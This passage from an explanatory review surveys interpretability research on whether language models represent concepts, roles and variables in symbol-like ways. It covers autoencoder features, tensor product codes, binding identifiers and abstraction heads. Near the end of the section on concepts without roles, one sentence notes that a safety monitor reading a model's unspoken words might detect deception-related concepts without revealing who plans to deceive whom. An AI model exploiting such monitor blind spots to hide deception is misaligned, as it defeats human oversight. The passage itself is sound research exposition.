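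In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty about the day moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days. When the two days were equally likely, the vector was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day for certain, but no further round towards the other day. The model thus appears to represent which day it is by category and how certain that day is by degree, in the same two dimensions.

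Weekdays are an easy case for the discrete account, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a model to learn about. Gupta and colleagues leave colours, which vary continuously, for later work. They caution that nobody fully understands why models respond so little to small changes near familiar activations, which limits what can be concluded from the steps.

### Is there a fixed set of atoms?

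A symbol system has a stock of basic symbols, as a written language has an alphabet. If a language model had such a stock, larger autoencoders should eventually stop finding new features. Templeton and colleagues did not reach that point with Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of the features in their smallest autoencoder and 35% in the middle one were never active in the test sample, which leaves roughly 1.0 million and 2.7 million working features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million, or 11 times as many as the smallest, although it was 32 times the size. This shortfall may not indicate a limit, because the researchers expected better training to reduce the number of inactive features.

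A larger autoencoder can produce new features without finding new concepts, because it sometimes divides one feature into several. This is called feature splitting. In one case, a single feature for San Francisco became eleven. Solinsky and Pakhomov probably encountered feature splitting too. In one set of sentences, they found eight features for plural nouns in the smallest Pythia model, three in Gemma and two in Llama. Some of the Pythia features behaved almost identically, and the researchers suspect that their autoencoders had split what is a single feature in the model.

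A related problem, absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the vector for a lemon is the sum of two orthogonal vectors of length 1, one for "citrus" and one for what is specific to lemons. An autoencoder that uses both features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If it learns a single lemon feature that points along the sum, it reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. The lemon feature has absorbed the citrus part. The citrus feature still activates for citrus fruits that have no feature of their own but not for lemons, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent lemons as citrus fruits.

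The penalty also tends to make an autoencoder represent a circle with many directions around it instead of two that span it. With two features at right angles, a point halfway between them incurs a penalty of 1.4, whereas a feature pointing straight at it incurs a penalty of 1. Engels and colleagues used this tendency to look for circles, grouping GPT-2 features with similar directions into 1,000 clusters and scoring each for irreducibility. The clusters for days, months and years ranked among the top 28. They found few other circles or curves they could interpret, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

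Whether a representation is discrete or continuous may sometimes depend only on how researchers describe it. For example, they can describe a language model's representation of its position in a document as a family of discrete features, each active over part of the range, or as a single curve along which the position varies. The number of features then depends on how finely they divide the curve.

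### Unspoken words

A different inventory comes from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, now or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For an activation vector h, the lens then calculates

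scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The result is a ranking of the words that h would tend to make the model say across many contexts.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted. The lens also picked up "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The study describes such contents as a small, changing set of unspoken words. Anthropic reports that a single one of these representations can serve several purposes, which is also one of the uses of symbols. For example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

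Some of this resemblance to words is built into the method, which assigns exactly one direction to each token in the vocabulary. In the basic version, a concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. There are also more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation vector can be broken down into words in many ways. The researchers favour breakdowns that use only a few words, but describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary. Each word's contribution can vary in strength, so finding that "France" is active does not show that the model treats it as simply on or off.

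The study supports word-like units in the sense of reusable contents with names, but these differ from the units in Boleda's argument. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude still wrote fluently and grammatically but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. Most of any near-discrete machinery the model has for grammar must therefore lie outside these representations.

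## How can a vector record who did what to whom?

A model that reads "cats chase dogs" has to represent more than the three concepts in the sentence, because "dogs chase cats" contains the same three. If the model just added up the word vectors, both sentences would get the same vector. The same is true of "4 − 7" and "7 − 4", and of "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". This is the binding problem again, with animals and roles in place of fruits and colours.

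### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a code that solves the problem by multiplication. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (elements such as cats) in roles (positions such as subject). Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a matrix containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Adding up the matrices for all the pairs gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure. To compare it with a network's activation vector h, researchers add a final step:

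h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here W converts the summed matrix into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant.

For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The example leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, as well as W and b. In "cats chase dogs", cats ⊗ subject has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while dogs ⊗ object has its 1 in the bottom right corner. In "dogs chase cats", the 1s are in the other two corners.

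| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the noun vectors | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Top row of the matrix | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Bottom row of the matrix | 0 1 | 1 0 |

To find the subject, multiply each matrix by the subject vector (1, 0):

"Cats chase dogs": (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), which is cats

"Dogs chase cats": (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), which is dogs

Multiplying by the object vector recovers the other animal in the same way.

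This works because the two role vectors are orthogonal. If object were (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows 1 0 and 1 1, and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying it by (1, −1) would give (1, 0), which is cats, because (1, −1) has an inner product of 1 with subject and 0 with object and so filters the object out. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

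The invented code in which 1010 1100 means that the dog chases the cat is also a tensor product representation. Its role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it lists the columns of the matrix one after the other. W can mix these numbers until none of them stands for a particular animal or role. This would make the code fully distributed, but "dog" would still contribute the same filler vector in either role. Evidence for tensor products therefore helps show whether a code is symbol-like, but not whether it depends on the input channel.

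### Fitting the code to small networks

Smolensky proposed a way to design a network. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent by themselves. Using a method called DISCOVER, they first guess which fillers and roles each input contains. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activation vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and run the rest of the network. The approximation accuracy is the percentage of new inputs for which the network still produces the whole correct output.

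The formula is restrictive enough to fail. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, it implies that

h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z)

because replacing Q with V in first place has to change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end.) They trained ten copies of four kinds of network on each task, including a transformer that had to squeeze the whole list into one vector. They then tried five sets of roles:

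| Set of roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the twelfth. The bag of words, which ignores order, did badly on all twelve. Neighbour roles always did worse than bidirectional ones, even though there were 35 times as many of them, so the good fit doesn't just come from having more vectors to adjust.

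The bag of words did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Most of these networks still kept some information about order, but they depended on it less.

### The full stop in seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, which can draw on everything before it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector, then gave that network the formula's vectors instead. They did this for seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

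For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect with both the real vectors and those from the formula. For longer sentences with varied grammar, bidirectional positions fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the reconstructing network to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The full stop seems to record mainly word order.

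On these longer sentences, the formula's vectors often worked better than the model's own. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the reconstructing network perfectly recovered 71% of sentences from the middle layer's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has the structure in an imperfect form, which the formula corrects. That is plausible, because the network had learned only from the model's own vectors. But the formula also receives the exact words and their positions, so it can restore information that the model's vector has blurred or lost.

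Since a newly trained network did the reading in these tests, they don't show that the language models use the structure themselves.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's own vectors

To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with the formula's while the model worked on six tasks. They did this at every layer, for every token in the part of the prompt that varied between problems. Three of the tasks were solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from syllogisms and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three were putting sentences into the passive, putting them into the present tense and turning them into questions.

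The most successful set of roles assumed that the vector at each token encodes that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would encode "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in that vector would combine its own position (subject noun) with that of "helped" (verb). The filler vectors had 100 numbers and the role vectors 50, so each matrix had 5,000 numbers, which W had to compress into the 2,880 of the model's own vectors.

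With its own vectors, GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks. The largest average drop in accuracy after the replacement was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles that let each vector encode only its own token did worse. But word positions alone did almost as well as grammatical roles on the three grammatical tasks.

The researchers did not change the vectors at later positions, where GPT-OSS works out its answer. The experiment therefore concerns how the model stores a problem, and reveals little about how it solves one. A short conventional program could also do all six tasks perfectly, which is not true of most of what people ask language models to do.

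### Moving "clever" from the subject to the object

If the model's vectors are sums of filler-role pairs, a researcher should be able to subtract one pair and add another. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", the edit is

h′ = h − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

McCoy and colleagues apply such edits to every vector that, according to the formula, contains the pair. GPT-OSS should then answer as if it had read the other sentence. The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and 90.3% succeeded on average. Some of the results were:

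| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other edits must have done considerably worse.

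When the researchers edited only the vector at the word itself, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role was much less effective. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in the vector at that word, while information about its role is also spread over the vectors at later words.

These edits might only have moved words to new places in the sequence, without affecting the grammar. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move a word by the same number of places. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian", one edit moves "popular" from fifth to eighth place, so that it describes the librarian. The other edit makes the same move in "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian". But the first edit moves the adjective into the object of the verb, while the second moves it out.

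The two edits change grammatical roles, but word order accounts for part of the effect in some sentences. If only word order mattered, the edits would be interchangeable. Each edit worked in 94–100% of cases on its own kind of sentence. On the other kind, the edits worked in at most 7% of cases when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, but in up to 61% when they contained relative clauses.

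### One feature for every pair?

A simpler code could explain many of these results and would also solve the binding problem. The model might have an unrelated feature for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues doubt this partly because it requires so many features. With 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, the model would have to learn 200,000, compared with 10,020 filler and role vectors. But superposition lets a model store a great many features, so the number alone doesn't rule this code out.

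A good fit does not show that an encoder uses tensor products. In the example with cats and dogs, each of the four possible pairs has its own corner of the matrix, so assigning one unit to each pair would produce the same matrices. McCoy and colleagues tested DISCOVER on two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. It fitted both well, although one used tensor products and the other gave every pair its own random vector.

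With tensor products, a researcher can calculate the code for a pair that was not in DISCOVER's data. Suppose the vector for foxes is (0.6, 0.8). The code for foxes as object must then be 0.6 times the code for cats as object plus 0.8 times the code for dogs as object, so the researcher doesn't need a sentence in which anything chases foxes. This calculation is impossible if every pair has an unrelated vector. When McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting, DISCOVER worked on those pairs in the encoder that used tensor products but failed completely in the other.

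The researchers then applied this test to the trained networks and compared the results with a demanding baseline. If a list contains n unseen pairs, someone who knows which words are left over but guesses where they go has a 1/n! chance of placing all of them correctly, which is 50% for two pairs and less than 1% for five.

For GPT-OSS, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 94% on syllogisms and about 100% on the programs and the three grammatical tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic. The researchers also used these examples to tune the method. On separate examples, arithmetic was again the only task on which accuracy did not clearly beat the baseline. Nearly all the small networks beat the baseline. The vectors at the full stop also beat it in all seven language models, except in some of the earliest layers.

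This is the best evidence against one feature per pair, but it depends on how researchers fit the formula. Without a penalty for using many dimensions, the formula can learn an unrelated vector for each pair. In three of the language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The test also doesn't show whether a model has separate features for a few common pairs in addition to a systematic code.

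McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the formula, and the networks were still trained on them. The result therefore doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a role the word never had in training. The researchers cite a 2020 study in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for the combinations that occur in training.

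### Does a good fit show that the network uses this code?

DISCOVER can fit a network that contains less information than the formula does. For example, if a network records only positions from the left, a formula with bidirectional roles can still match it if the positions from the right have no effect on the formula's output. In the GPT-OSS experiments, the researchers' software identified the grammatical roles, so the good fit alone can't show that GPT-OSS had identified them too. The edits that distinguished grammar from word order are better evidence that it had.

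The edits also test the role of the error, which is the difference between the model's actual vector and the formula's vector. Substitution removes this error, while an edit keeps the error from the original sentence and changes only the rest. A successful edit therefore shows that the error doesn't contain a second copy of the old structure strong enough to override the new one. Beyond that, we would expect edits to succeed if the formula fits, because an edit produces roughly the vector that the model would have computed for the other sentence.

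A good fit doesn't identify the exact code either. McCoy and colleagues point out that the main other proposals for combining fillers with roles are special cases of the formula. Even simple addition is one, because if every filler and role vector contains an extra number fixed at 1, the tensor product includes copies of f and r, which W can extract and add. A good fit is therefore evidence for a broad family of codes in which fillers and roles have their own vectors.

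Because the edits often but not always succeed, McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. They do not claim that networks compute tensor products, and they leave to future work how networks build these vectors and how later layers read them.

### Binding by adding a label

Adding a role vector to a filler vector is enough to record who did what to whom if each sum holds only one pair. A transformer can do this by storing cats + subject at one token and dogs + object at another. If it added all four vectors together, the total would be the same whichever animal was the subject.

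Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such a code. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts, for example one that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, then asked which city one of the two people lives in. According to their hypothesis, the model gives each person and their country a shared label, called a binding identifier. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. If a is a country and k the number of its pair, the vector at the country is

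h = f(a) + b(k)

The vector at each person's name has the same form, with its own versions of f and b.

When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for one country with those for a different country from another text, the model changed its answer about the resident of the replaced country but not about the other person. They also altered the model's information about word positions so that the two names, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped places. This made little difference, so the label is not simply a word's place in the text.

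To test whether the model adds the label, they subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. This gives b(1) − b(0), the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the labels without changing the countries. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct for the original text.

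| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels makes the model give each person the other's city. Swapping both sets restores the correct answers, so the edits are not just damaging the model. Random vectors have almost no effect.

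Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and identifiers from one task worked in others. But they are not universal, because the model bound entities differently on one question-answering task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports that the diversity of the training data seems to determine whether binding identifiers appear.

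The labels can be attached to any name or country, as a symbol-like code requires, but they are not discrete. Weighted sums of two labels also work as labels, and the closer together two labels are, the harder it is for the model to tell them apart.

### Where retrieval fails

Feng and Steinhardt's main tests used only two people, so every pair was either the first or the last in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using ten tasks. Retrieval based on the order in which pairs were mentioned worked well near the beginning and end of the text, but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle.

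The models compensated by using two other mechanisms. If a text lists what many people love, including "Ann loves pie", and the question is who loves pie, the lexical mechanism finds "Ann" through the word bound to it, "pie", while the reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to "Ann". Both give a sharper signal than order of mention, so the models can retrieve the right item wherever it appears in the text. Retrieval through a particular word resembles a general rule less than matching abstract labels does, so the combination is only partly symbol-like.

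### Concepts without roles

A model can record roles in its residual stream without recording them in every part of it. Anthropic's researchers left open whether the unspoken words that their Jacobian lens picks out are only a list of active concepts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* on one Qwen and two Gemma models. They used sentences in which the same person, such as a doctor, either gives or receives treatment, and varied word order and construction so that neither indicated the role.

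A linear probe on the full residual stream identified the person's role almost perfectly. In all three models, the probe did worse on the part of the stream that the lens can read than on a random part with the same number of dimensions.

Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the activations along a direction meant to make the doctor the one who acts. If this changed the binding, it should mainly affect sentences in which the doctor is acted on, and so shrink the difference between those and sentences in which the doctor acts. If it only made the model more likely to answer "the doctor", it would affect both kinds equally. The push changed answers about roles in two of the three models, but it changed the binding no more than control pushes of the same strength did.

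Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged binding in only one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT. In the other two, most of the information used for binding must lie outside those directions. A safety monitor that reads a model's unspoken words might therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without revealing which one plans to deceive the other.

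## Do language models compute with variables?

In algebra, x + x = 2x whatever number x stands for. A variable in a language model would similarly be an internal state that marks a position in a pattern, so that one rule could apply to whatever fills that position. To compute with variables, a model must not only bind fillers to roles but also work out a rule about the roles and apply it to new fillers. Evidence of variables bears on whether a model's code is symbol-like, but has little bearing on how many units the code is spread over.

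### One prompt in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama-3.1 70B. They gave it prompts such as:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The first two lines are examples, and the model has to complete the third. In both examples the last item repeats the first, a pattern called ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the last item had repeated the second, the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "ixe". The researchers chose the tokens at random and used different ones in each line, so knowing which tokens usually occur together would not help. Llama completed 95% of the prompts correctly. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on patterns of this kind, and the results became the basis for an argument that human thought involves symbols.

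Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in turn.

Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last item of each example. At the second "iac", the head's query matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value vector the head then copies mainly carries the first token's position in its line (here, "first"), whereas most heads would copy information about the token itself. The vector at the second "iac" therefore gains a mark meaning roughly "same as the first item", which the researchers call the variable A. The second "ptest", a different token, gains the same mark.

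Symbolic induction heads are in the middle layers and work at the final caret, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the last item of each example. Both items carry A, so the heads predict that A comes next.

Retrieval heads in later layers turn the variable back into a token. They attend to the item in the third line that corresponds to A, "ks", and copy it. This works only if the model has already linked A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes this link by adding a label to the token's vector, as with binding identifiers.

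The variable thus works as a pointer. The model first computes where the answer is and only then fetches it.

### Separating a token from its role

If two prompts differ in both rule and answer, a patch from one to the other could change the output by carrying either. Yang and colleagues therefore constructed prompts that separate the two:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
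|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Other rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, last line swapped (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The original and the ABB prompt have the same answer, "ks". If a head's output encodes the token "ks", copying it from the ABB prompt into the original should change nothing. If the output encodes the variable B, copying it should push the model towards "ixe", because "ixe" is the B item in the original's last line. Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, a head that only passed on the answer could not produce this effect.

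To find retrieval heads, the researchers patched in activations from the prompt with the swapped last line. That prompt has the same rule but a different answer, so patching a head that carries the token should change the output, while patching one that carries the variable should not.

Their mediation score for a patch is how much it raises the model's score for "ixe" relative to "ks". Suppose "ks" scores 12 and "ixe" scores 8 before the patch, and they score 11 and 10 afterwards. The difference rises from −4 to −1, so the mediation score is 3, even though the model still answers "ks". The measure can therefore detect a head that contributes to the answer but can't change it alone. Llama has 5,120 heads, and some would score above zero by chance. The researchers therefore counted only heads that scored above a threshold, set so that the probability of even one head exceeding it by chance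 was less than 5%.

The heads that passed were located where the proposal predicted. Patches that carried the variable worked at the last item of each example in early layers and at the final caret in middle layers. Patches that carried the token worked at the final caret in later layers.

### Do the heads do what their names suggest?

The attention patterns also matched. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the last item of an example to the first item in ABA prompts and to the second item in ABB prompts. The pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

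For a further test, Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts that combined the same tokens with different rules and answers. If a head represents variables, its outputs should be alike whenever the variable is the same. If it represents tokens, they should be alike whenever the token is. The correlations with these two predictions were:

| Heads | Same variable | Same token |
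|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the first two groups of heads depend mostly on the variable but also partly on the token. A linear probe trained to distinguish A from B with one set of tokens scored over 98% on prompts with entirely different tokens, for both groups. Some directions in the outputs therefore represent the variable in the same way whatever the token is.

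The outputs followed the variable less closely on prompts that Llama got wrong. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.49 on errors and 0.63 on correct answers. We would expect this if the mistakes came partly from misrepresenting the variable.

The clearest evidence that the model depends on these heads came from deleting them. As the researchers deleted the highest-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. Deleting the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only after almost every head in the model was gone.

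The same circuit could be described more simply, with the "variable" as just an item's position in its line, since A always comes first and B second in both patterns. Yang and colleagues partly tested this in the symbolic induction heads, using four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' keys and queries followed the item's position (correlations of 0.73 and 0.63) much more closely than the preceding variable (0.29 and 0.33). They might have followed the preceding variable if they worked like ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Instead, the heads seem to find the correct column of the prompt, then read off which earlier column it repeats.

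That is still an abstract operation because it works for any tokens, but it is simpler than manipulating variables in algebra, where x can appear anywhere in an expression.

### Which models have these heads?

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested solved the patterns almost perfectly with ten examples, and all had significant heads of each kind in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did badly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

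The GPT-2 models did have heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, so a high score on one of these tests does not show that a model has the whole circuit. It is also unclear what the symbolic induction heads in GPT-2 operate on if nothing supplies them with variables.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked what the examples in a prompt contribute. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99% after ten. It relied mostly on the same attention heads throughout, and their mediation scores grew up to eightfold. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, but the ranking of heads was less stable in Qwen 3-4B.

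Wessel then removed the examples, leaving Gemma with only two tokens to continue. It followed the ABA pattern 1% of the time. This rose to 56% when Wessel copied in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a prompt with ten ABA examples. When the outputs came from an ABB prompt, Gemma continued the same two tokens with the ABB answer 73% of the time. Copying in the retrieval heads' outputs alone raised the ABA figure only to 18%, so the copied outputs were not simply giving Gemma the answer. Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the model's weights and that the examples supply its input.

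### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads resemble attention heads that researchers had already found by another method and used to make function vectors. To make a function vector for opposites, researchers run a model on many prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", average each of these heads' outputs at the last position, and add the averages together. When they add this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a new word with no examples, the model often gives the word's opposite.

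A function vector is a candidate for a symbol-like rule because it separates the operation from the word it applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that if such a vector could perform its task on arbitrary inputs, language models might have a kind of systematic representation.

Yang and colleagues found that the heads with high scores for symbolic induction were largely those that contribute to function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). The overlap with ordinary induction heads was slight (0.11). When they measured function vectors at the last item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the contributing heads overlapped with symbol abstraction heads (0.47). They suggest that symbol abstraction heads compute the function for each example and symbolic induction heads combine the results.

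A correlation between scores does not show that the two do the same job, so Wessel tested this by intervention. Adding a function vector for ABA to Gemma 2-2B raised its success without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Deleting parts of the circuit at the same time gave these results:

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
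| Function vector, symbolic induction heads deleted | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads deleted | 13% | 29% |

The vector can fully replace the symbolic induction heads for ABB but only partly for ABA. In both cases the model still needs its retrieval heads to find the token. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, so these results show what the later heads can do with an exaggerated signal. The patches between prompts used normal activations and had a smaller effect.

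### Variables that keep traces of their content

Wessel tested whether symbolic induction heads represent the rule independently of the tokens by patching them from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked about as well as patching from prompts with the same tokens. For ABA prompts with one example, both patches raised accuracy to 83%. In Gemma, the patch with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of the patch with the same tokens, and in Qwen only 52%. Those two models appear to represent the rule partly in a form that applies to any token and partly in a form that depends on the tokens in the examples.

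In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that such traces might explain content effects. People often judge the same logical argument differently depending on what it is about, and language models show similar effects. This explanation is plausible, but random tokens test it poorly because the model has learned few associations with them.

A task's function vector can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice English questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

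In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", and tried to push the model towards the English antonym. A function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead favoured the beginnings of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

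Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English open-ended prompts, 54 when they came from French ones and 35 when they came from multiple-choice questions. But they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, and they were generally weaker than function vectors when the formats matched. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads, with at most four in common between the top 20 for each in any model.

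These models therefore contain a fairly abstract code for relations, but the heads that most affect their answers use a code tied to the format. Yang and colleagues' ABA and ABB prompts all used the same format, with carets and line breaks. Their probe showed that the code for A carries over to new tokens, but they did not test whether it carries over to prompts with a different format.

### Training a network to develop variables

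Researchers can't tell from a large model's training data why it developed these heads, because the data is too big and varied. Li and Webb therefore trained networks from scratch on patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt contained one ABA or ABB example and two further tokens, and the network had to predict the next token. Their main network was a transformer with the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2.

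To compare networks, they measured how easily they could swap one variable for the other. They averaged the activations at the last token of the example over many ABA prompts, giving a vector e(A), and over ABB prompts made from the same tokens, giving e(B). In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activation h at that position in every layer:

h ← h − e(A) + e(B)

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the difference between the rules is encoded as a direction that works for new tokens and that later layers use.

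The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

| What varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Tokens reserved for one role | near 0% if all were | 98% if none were |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The networks trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is expected. The experiment with reserved tokens is more informative. In its most extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could learn each token's role without comparing tokens within a prompt. The network trained this way stayed near maximum accuracy on ordinary new prompts, but its flip rate was near zero. A network's high accuracy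 therefore doesn't show that it has variables of this kind.

Li and Webb also reversed the roles, so that tokens reserved for A appeared as B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on fully reserved tokens failed. Networks with a much larger vocabulary succeeded, even though each token had appeared in only one role in training. Learning the role of each of thousands of tokens may be harder than learning to compare them.

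The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because the patterns also differed in length. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBA. The effect could come partly from the longer patterns.

Low diversity mostly delayed the use of variables rather than preventing it. Li and Webb took most of their measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy, but when they trained networks with small vocabularies far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Unexpectedly, with 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, whereas the twelve-layer one had a flip rate of 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) likewise reports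 that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

Yang and colleagues had thought variables might appear only in models above a certain size or with enough training data. Since a transformer with GPT-2's dimensions can learn the task, GPT-2's failure probably has more to do with its training than its size. However, learning only this task is easier than learning it along with English.

### Variables without attention

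The proposed circuit in Llama consists of attention heads. Li and Webb removed parts of the attention mechanism to test whether a network needs it to develop variables. Transformers that used the same vector for queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%, as did transformers whose feed-forward weights differed at every position. Replacing the inner product between queries and keys with a small learned network reduced the flip rate to about 90%.

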